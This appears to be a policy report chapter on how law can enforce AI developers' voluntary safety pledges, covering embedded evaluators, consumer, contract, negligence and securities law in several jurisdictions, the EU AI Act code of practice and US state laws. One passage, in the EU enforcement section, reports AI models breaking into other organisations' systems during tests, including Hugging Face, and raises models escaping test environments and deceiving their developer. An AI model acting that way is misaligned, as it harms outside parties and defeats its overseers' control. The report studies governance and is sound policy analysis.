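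The companies' newest pledge is to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and follow its models as it builds them. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for such evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

By December, OpenAI had announced that it was letting evaluators in, which the newsletter writer thezvi describes in *AI #197* as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". OpenAI, at least, has therefore started to act on the promise, though "some form" could mean anything from a desk and a full set of test results to an occasional visit. Amodei had also published a second essay by then, which included steps Anthropic had taken on its own towards the legislation he wants.

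The promise of embedded evaluators is separate from the Accord signatories' commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor can examine a company's controls at set intervals, but an evaluator present during training could see a test going wrong, or notice that a team had skipped one, while there was still time to act.

How much the evaluators add will depend on who hires them and whom they may report to. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful when the plants no longer chose and paid them, and an evaluator whom a developer can dismiss has the same incentive to understate problems. If evaluators may report only to the company's management, their warnings will reach only the people who want to release the model. The Future of Life Institute has criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the internal group that advises them on safety, and says it is unclear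 whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. An evaluator who could publish a warning without the company's permission would give outsiders information to act on, even if the evaluator could not stop the release.

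## How existing law can hold a firm to a voluntary promise

When an AI developer breaks a public promise, somebody can often take it to court, even though it had no duty to make the promise. Courts ask whether the company misled its customers or investors, broke a contract, or failed to take reasonable care, since they seldom enforce a public promise on its own. The published promise can help to prove any of these claims.

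### Deceptive practices in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the test the FTC has used since the 1980s, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

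The FTC has applied this test to voluntary codes. In 2012 it accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about how Google tracked them. One charge was that Google had claimed to follow an advertising trade group's code, which required members to disclose how they collected data, but had not followed it. Google paid $22.5 million to settle.

The FTC could seek that penalty only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat the deception and may require outside audits for 20 years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual shortcut for recovering consumers' money. A company that breaks an order risks a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no fine when it settled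 its first case over broken privacy promises in 2011, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. A company that breaks a promise for the first time therefore faces little beyond legal fees, bad publicity and the burden of the order.

Lawyers saw early on that Section 5 might apply to AI pledges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that a company could face an FTC case for breaking its 2023 commitments because it had made them publicly. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* goes further and calls the commitments enforceable.

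The same argument works for parts of the White House Accord of 2026. If a signatory tells customers that an outside auditor checks its controls under the Accord, but it never hired one, it has made a false statement of fact about its service. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord refers to building "trust with customers and the public", which would help the FTC argue that the signatories were addressing consumers. A complaint that the controls were not "robust" would be much harder to win, because buyers don't treat the word as a specific claim. The FTC would also need to show that a company had adopted the dates added in December as its own.

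The FTC may not bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, and he may not want to sue over an agreement that the president presents as a success. The agency has been willing to stretch Section 5 for other purposes. In July 2026, it proposed a policy stating that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed reasons (Holland & Knight, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the FTC may have no viable case, because liability usually requires a material representation, omission or promise, and the Center doubted that the major providers' statements to users would suffice. A specific safety commitment on a sales page would be much better evidence.

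The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed this on 30 September. The investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI compulsory demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* adds that the demands ran to 50 pages and also covered marketing materials. With the marketing materials and the safety records, investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether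 it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). Texas has filed a similar case under its own deceptive practices law (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI says it has worked with experts to reduce the risks and add safeguards. These suits concern marketing and product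 design rather than a broken voluntary code, but if a court accepts them, a suit over such a code would be easier to bring.

### Kasky v. Nike

Companies often talk about their codes outside advertisements, for instance when they answer critics. In the 1990s Nike responded to reports of abuse at its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers were paid at least what local law required. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising.

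Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the US Constitution protects even mistaken statements. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual claims about its own operations, when made to likely buyers, are commercial speech, which a state may forbid if it is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a decision. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a labour monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

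Until 2004, anyone could sue a firm for deception on behalf of the Californian public and ask for an injunction or for customers' money back. California's voters changed the law that year, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the deception. A subscriber who paid for an AI service because of a false safety claim might meet that test.

A broken promise is harder to challenge as deception than a false report. If a developer sincerely promises in January to have its models audited and changes its mind in June, the promise was not a lie. The developer begins to mislead people if it leaves the promise on its website after deciding to break it. If it announces in advance that its next model will follow weaker rules, it has probably not deceived anyone, or at least not anyone who subscribes after the announcement.

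### Codes of conduct in EU consumer law

Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 largely avoids this problem of timing, because breaching a code can itself be the misleading practice. The company must have committed to following the code and must say so in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement or a sales page. The commitment must be verifiable, and firm rather than aspirational. The breach must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have made.

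"We will publish our auditor's name by 31 December" would meet the requirement that a commitment be firm and verifiable, while "we aim to lead the industry in safety" would not. One company's own policy may not count as a code, because the directive defines a code as rules for the "traders", plural, who undertake to follow it. Another part of Article 6 covers false information about the extent of a trader's commitments, so a company that misdescribes its own policy may still be liable. The directive protects only consumers, so a hospital that buys access to a model would have to rely on other law.

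Member states decide who may bring a case. They usually allow public authorities and consumer organisations to do so, and some also allow competitors. Courts can order the company to stop, and since 2022 consumers have been entitled to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. If authorities in several member states act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

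No leading judgment applies Article 6(2)(b) to a company's ethical code. The best-known dispute of this kind involved the German supermarket chain Lidl. In 2010 a consumer organisation in Hamburg sued over advertising that claimed decent working conditions at Lidl's suppliers and referred to an industry code Lidl had joined. Workers in Bangladesh had described much worse conditions. Lidl withdrew the advertising, and the case ended without a judgment.

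### Contracts and the people outside them

A company can also put its code into a contract, but the people the code is meant to protect are often not parties to that contract. The leading American case is *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2009. In 1992 Wal-Mart had written standards for its foreign suppliers on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and it included them in its supply contracts. Workers at factories in five countries, including China and Bangladesh, said that their employers routinely broke the standards and that Wal-Mart had failed to enforce them.

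The workers relied on a sentence saying that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to implement and monitor the standards. Under American law, an outsider can enforce a contract if one party owes the other a duty and they intended the outsider to benefit. The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. Adams on Contract Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* supports this reading, despite the word "will". The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and a supplier has little reason to want its customer to commit to monitoring it.

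LexPlug's *Doe v. Walmart Stores* summarises the workers' three other claims, all of which failed: that Wal-Mart was their joint employer, that it had been negligent, and that it had unjustly enriched itself through their mistreatment. Littler, an employment law firm, explains that the joint employer claim failed because nothing showed that Wal-Mart controlled the workers from day to day. The court dismissed the case without a trial, so it never decided whether the workers' account was true.

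An AI developer's contract with a business customer could have the same gap. If the contract lets the developer inspect how the customer uses a model, a person harmed by the customer probably can't sue the developer for not inspecting. The parties can prevent this by naming who may enforce the term. English law has allowed outsiders to enforce such terms since 1999, and the Bangladesh Accord went further by making unions parties to the contract.

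A promise to the public can become a contract if it offers people something in return for an act. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a supposed remedy advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using it as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and won the £100. The company had also advertised a £1,000 bank deposit as a sign of its sincerity, which helped persuade the judges that it meant to be bound. Most AI pledges ask nothing of the public, so a court is unlikely to treat them as offers. A developer that put its safety commitments in its terms of service would be more clearly bound, though a customer would struggle to prove a financial loss from a breach that had not yet hurt anyone.

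### Policies as evidence of a duty of care

People who suffer physical harm may be able to sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. A parent company does not normally owe such a duty just because it owns the subsidiary that did the damage, but under two UK Supreme Court decisions, the parent's published policies can help to create one.

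In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers asked an English court to hear their claim over pollution from a copper mine. They were suing the mine's owner and its London-based parent company, Vedanta, which had claimed responsibility in published material for environmental standards across the group. The court held that a parent's liability depends on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the subsidiary's operations. A parent may also be responsible if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then doesn't. In *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), a case about oil spills in Nigeria, the court rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never give rise to a duty of care.

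Both rulings decided only that the claims were arguable enough to go ahead in England. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. Even if a company owes them a duty of care, claimants have to prove what caused their losses. In October 2026, Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reported that Shell was fighting claims from Nigerian communities by arguing that thieves had caused most of the damage.

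An AI developer might publish a policy saying that its central safety team approves every release by its subsidiaries. If the team ignored a dangerous release and people were hurt, the victims could cite the policy as evidence that the developer had taken on responsibility. They would face a serious obstacle if a criminal had used the model, because English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing. The remedy would be damages, so nobody could bring a claim over a breach of the policy that hurt no one.

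### Non-binding standards and Milieudefensie v. Shell

Dutch judges have used codes more ambitiously. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell under a part of the Dutch Civil Code that makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper social conduct. Judges decide what these standards require by drawing on sources such as legislation, fundamental rights and expert reports. Dutch law lets associations sue on behalf of people with similar interests, and the courts let Milieudefensie represent residents of the Netherlands, though not the world's population.

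In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's net emissions, including those from customers' use of its products, by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The court relied partly on the UN Guiding Principles, which it treated as a standard for companies wherever they operate. On Shell's appeal, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) noted that Shell had endorsed both the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines and was a founding member of the Global Compact. The judges discussed these non-binding texts when deciding what could be expected of the company. They also considered how serious a danger is, how much a company contributes to it, and how much it can do about it.

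Shell nevertheless won its appeal. The judges accepted that the duty of care can require a company to limit its emissions even where no statute does, as Houthoff's *The Hague Court of Appeal denies all claims in climate case* (2024) explains. But they found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut its emissions. They also thought that an order covering customers' emissions might achieve nothing, because other companies could sell the fuel Shell stopped selling. Nollkaemper's *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* warns against reading the judgment as an authoritative finding that companies have no duty to reduce emissions.

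The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. It is reviewing the law and the reasoning and will not take new evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) expected a decision in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects one in the second or third quarter. Also in May 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. According to Chambers, the court did not accept that courts have a role in setting such duties.

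The G7's Hiroshima code refers AI developers to the same two sets of principles, so a Dutch claimant could try a similar argument against a developer. The developer would answer, as Shell did, that a rival will supply whatever it withholds. That answer is fairly strong against an order meant to reduce the world's total risk, but much weaker if the developer's own model injured the claimant. The lack of an agreed number might also matter less if the developer has published its own threshold.

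### Promises to investors

Under the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, people who buy or sell a company's shares can claim damages if they show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, and it does not have to prove that investors lost money.

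Courts often treat a code of conduct as too vague to support such a claim. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code, which he had promoted in public. Investors sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would comply. By contrast, the mining company Massey Energy had made specific claims about its safety record before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers in 2010. A judge let its investors' lawsuit go ahead, and the case settled for $265 million.

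A company that is about to list its shares faces more legal risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can recover losses from a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer could therefore be liable if its filing falsely states that outside experts review every major release. Anthropic published its filing for a share offering in October 2026, and Asianet Newsable reports that it warned investors about likely government scrutiny. Such warnings offer some protection, but not if a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

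Investors can recover only what they lose on their shares. If a developer breaks a safety promise and its share price rises because the new model sells well, investors have no loss to recover, no matter how much danger the breach creates for everyone else.

### Chinese law

China has no close equivalent of Article 6(2)(b), but several of its laws could apply to a broken pledge. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the Advertising Law forbid false or misleading commercial claims. Under the first, a market regulator can order a company to stop and fine it up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000). That is a small sum for a large developer, but officials have much more power over such companies under China's AI-specific rules.

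Chinese consumers can claim three times what they paid, with a minimum of 500 yuan, if a seller defrauds them. Prosecutors and provincial or national consumer associations can also sue when a practice harms large numbers of consumers. Under the Civil Code, an advertisement can count as an offer if its terms are definite enough and it shows that the company intends to be bound.

The most direct rule is Article 84 of China's Securities Law. A company that issues securities must disclose its public commitments and compensate investors who lose money because it breaks one. The same applies to its directors and controlling shareholders. The Shanghai Financial Court has used the rule against company insiders who announced that they would buy shares and then didn't. Investors need not show that the promise was false when the insiders made it, which makes this rule stricter than its American counterpart.

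Nobody appears to have used Article 84 for a safety pledge, and a court might limit it to commitments about shares and finances. The article also applies mainly to securities traded in mainland China. Two well-known Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong, which has its own securities law. Most of the Chinese AI industry's pledges are too general for a court to tell when a company has broken one.

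### One broken promise in four jurisdictions

Suppose Company C has joined an industry code that says, "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on the code's biology test until an outside evaluator has approved the release in writing." Company C sells subscriptions to consumers in the United States, the EU, England and China, and its sales page in all four places says that it follows the code. Its new model scores 72% on the test. The evaluator asks for another month, but Company C releases the model anyway. Nobody has been hurt, and the company has not changed its sales page.

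The sentence is definite, and an investigator can check it against the test result and the evaluator's letter. Company C could still argue that its launch was not a "release". It could also argue that people choose a chatbot for its usefulness and ignore safety codes. The second argument is stronger, but Company C has weakened it by advertising the code on its subscription page.

In the United States, the FTC could treat the unchanged sales page as a false claim, and a state could add penalties. In the EU, the facts closely fit Article 6(2)(b). British consumer law has a similar rule on codes of conduct, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In China, the regulator could treat the page as false publicity. A consumer there seeking triple damages would probably have to show that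 Company C deceived customers on purpose.

| Jurisdiction | Strongest claim | Who could act | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deceptive practice under the FTC Act or state law | The FTC, a state attorney general; in some states, a consumer who lost money | Showing that the promise mattered to buyers | An order from the FTC, without a fine for a first breach; possible state penalties |
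| EU | Breach of a code under Article 6(2)(b) | Consumer authorities and organisations; competitors in some countries | Showing a likely effect on an average consumer's decision | An order to stop, possible fines, and remedies for consumers |
| England | Breach of a code under British consumer law | The Competition and Markets Authority | The same effect on consumers | An order, and a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
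| China | False or misleading publicity | The market regulator; consumers and prosecutors in some cases | The regulator's willingness to act; intent, in a fraud claim | An order and a fine of up to 2 million yuan |

None of these remedies would necessarily take the model off the market. A company can usually comply with an order against misleading consumers by removing the misleading statement, so Company C could delete the sentence and keep selling the model. To enforce the promise itself, a court or regulator would have to order Company C to suspend the release until the evaluator approved it, and such orders are rare in consumer cases.

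If Company C had announced before the release that it was leaving the code, most of the claims would disappear. People who had already subscribed might still be able to cancel or get money back, especially in the EU, but new customers would struggle to argue that the company had misled them. If someone later used the model to injure people, the victims could cite the missing approval as evidence of carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that the evaluator's extra month would have prevented the harm.

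### Whether liability makes firms promise less

Critics can object that all these legal routes will lead companies to promise less. After *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, a lawyer will advise a client to write "may inspect" instead of "will inspect". After *Vedanta*, a cautious parent company might supervise its subsidiaries less, or at least say less about it. The EU rule does not cover aspirational commitments, so a company can reduce its risk by making its code of conduct vaguer.

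Nike's conduct is some evidence for the objection. After the California ruling, it decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. It resumed in 2005 with a report that named its supplier factories, but by then the case was over and California had narrowed the right to sue. Nike therefore seems to have paused its reporting because of the lawsuit.

A related complaint is that companies do not always volunteer freely. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner suspected that the White House had bargained with the signatories of the 2023 commitments and might have threatened companies that refused. They were astonished by a report that the FTC might treat departures from the commitments as deception. If the government pressed companies to sign, it would be using consumer law to enforce rules Congress never passed. A company in that position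 can reduce its legal risk by not advertising the promise to customers, though it can't stop the White House from advertising it.

Supporters of liability can reply that a promise has little value if a company would make it only when nobody could enforce it, and that such a promise may do harm if people rely on it. Enforceability also lets customers distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because if a breach is expensive, a company that doesn't expect to keep a promise has a reason not to make it. Some companies do accept enforceable terms, as brands did when they joined the Bangladesh Accord.

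The reply is convincing for specific prohibitions, such as a promise never to sell users' medical conversations, but less so for candid reports about accidents and failed tests. Outsiders need those reports to detect breaches, and a company that expects a lawsuit over every admission will write fewer of them. Courts and regulators can reduce this problem by penalising false statements and broken firm commitments while treating an honest report of a failure as a reason for leniency. They can do little about a company that says nothing, because most of these legal claims depend on something the company chose to publish.

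## Laws that adopt the content of voluntary codes

A law can also require companies to publish commitments. Legislators rarely want to settle every technical detail in the statute, so they draw on codes that companies already use. The European Union imposes general duties on AI developers, and a code describes how developers can meet them. California requires each large developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

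The EU's arrangement predates its regulation of AI. Since 1985, much of its product law has set broad duties, such as making toys safe, and left the details to technical standards. Authorities presume that a toy maker who follows the standard has obeyed the law, while one who doesn't must prove the toy is safe in some other way.

### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. All of these companies must document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the company must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The act describes these further duties in only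 a few lines, so a company can't tell from it how much testing is enough.

Thirteen independent experts drafted a code to answer such questions, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Their *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk but no numerical performance targets. The drafters tightened the reporting duties instead. They cut the commitments to ten in the final version, which appeared on 10 July, two months late.

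Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each new model, the developer assesses at least the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk by what the model can measurably do, tests the model, and normally has independent evaluators test it too. It may skip the independent tests if the model is as safe as one already on the market or if it can't find qualified evaluators. If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. Otherwise, it reports to the AI Office why it judged the risk acceptable, normally by the time of release. It must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

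The developer still decides what risk is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify that decision to a regulator that sees the full documents and can disagree. The public sees much less because, under the code, developers need only publish summaries, and only where these help to manage the risks.

### Who signed and what the others must show

About 26 companies had signed the EU's AI code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

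xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports, and must show by other means that it meets the act's duties on copyright and transparency. Meta signed nothing, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a non-signatory must demonstrate compliance "through other means", and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. For example, a non-signatory that used no outside evaluators would have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were good enough. A signatory that used none would have to show that one of the code's exceptions applied,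 which is a narrower but more predictable argument.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which may be less than it earns from a model it should not have released. The Commission can also take away those earnings, at least in Europe, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling models, which a spokesman said on 11 September it could do "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

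The only enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information. The AI Office sent the first in late August 2026 (on the 24th according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October.

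The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore think the act does not apply. A Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the law has much the same gap as the companies' own frameworks, which focus on release. Hardwareluxx does not report that the Commission has found a breach or imposed a sanction.

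### Whether the EU code is still voluntary

Signing the code is voluntary in the sense used here, since no law requires it. There is no deadline for signing, xAI chose to sign only one of the three chapters, and Meta has not signed any. Some early signatories have disappeared from the European Commission's list, including Accexible, which was on it in April 2026 but not in September.

Companies have strong reasons to sign the EU code of practice. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the AI Act allows the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers either to sign the code or to comply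 with its three chapters "another way". The AI Office therefore judges all providers against the code, whether or not they have signed it.

A company can choose only how to prove that it has met its duties. If it declines to sign the code, it can use a different test for biological risks, but it must still assess systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but most of the duties in the code apply even to companies that don't sign. The 1986 sanctions law had a similar effect on American companies in South Africa, because it required most of them to follow a code.

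### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

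The requirement to comply makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Even if the policy containing that commitment counted as Anthropic's framework under the law, the company only had to publish a justification, which it did in its announcement. Zhu found that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which follows the statute's wording on justifications almost exactly. A company can put what the law requires in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, where California's penalties may not apply. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires companies to list every change, so they can also continue to make undisclosed revisions.

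California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. A late amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it or wanted changes.

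New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now resembles California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and is creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers.

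| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ calculations, for the presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁶ calculations, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
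| Who may act | The European Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits may achieve little if auditors only confirm that a company has followed its own framework, as the certification of chemical companies showed.

The American penalties are small relative to what the deterrence condition requires. If a developer would lose $5 billion by delaying a model for three months, a $1 million penalty wouldn't persuade it to delay, even if it were certain to be caught. A court might count several violations, but it would have to count thousands to change the developer's decision. These laws are more likely to work through what they make public, such as an admission that a model failed a test.

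### Which duties began as pledges

California's legislature acknowledged that safety frameworks were already an industry practice, but it legislated because some developers' reports were not consistent or complete enough. Most of the main duties in both places have a precedent in an earlier pledge.

| Duty | Earlier pledge | In the EU code | In California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework with thresholds | Company policies from 2023; Seoul, 2024 | The AI Office receives it | The company publishes it |
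| Report on what a model can do | White House, 2023 | A report to the AI Office for each model | A public report for each model |
| Let outsiders test models | White House, 2023 | Required, with exceptions | The framework describes the company's approach |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | Required | The framework describes the company's practices |
| Share information about incidents | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Reports to the authorities | Reports to the state's emergency office |
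| Stop if risks exceed the limit | Seoul, 2024 | Required | Only if the company's framework promises it |

The promise to stop is the most demanding in the table, and California left it to the companies. Most of what lawmakers added concerns enforcement. California, for instance, protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

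### Whether one market's law sets a worldwide minimum

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because the European market is too big to leave and a single product is cheaper than several. Her argument depends on whether a company can divide its business by market, and for an AI developer this varies from duty to duty. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft for customers in one country alone. The results of a test for biological risks apply wherever the model is used, and anyone with an internet connection can read a framework published to comply with California law. But the developer can easily delay a release or switch off a feature in one country.

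OpenAI and Anthropic are the best examples of companies applying legal requirements beyond the jurisdictions that impose them. OpenAI's general governance document covers all four risks in the EU code. Anthropic's published compliance framework gives readers everywhere the justifications that California requires. But both companies had safety frameworks before either law existed, so it's hard to say how much they would have done without the laws.

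In 2024 Meta said it would not release its image-handling models in the EU because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to such models from people and companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about data protection, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that a developer can divide its market even when anyone can download the model.

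The claim is therefore plausible for security and testing but weak for decisions about release. A worldwide minimum also needs substantive requirements to spread, and California's law mostly spreads a duty to disclose. A company with a weak framework can meet that duty in every country without becoming any safer.

There is better evidence that legislatures copy one another than that they copy voluntary codes. New York replaced much of the text of its AI safety law with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and a Utah bill used the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Copying can also lower a standard, as it did with New York's penalties.

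### The American debate on overriding state laws

The US Constitution lets Congress override, or preempt, state laws, and the technology industry has asked it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

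Such pressure can work without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill failed in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

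In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal ones. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Large developers would undergo annual independent audits, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A Senate draft that Reuters reported in September would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

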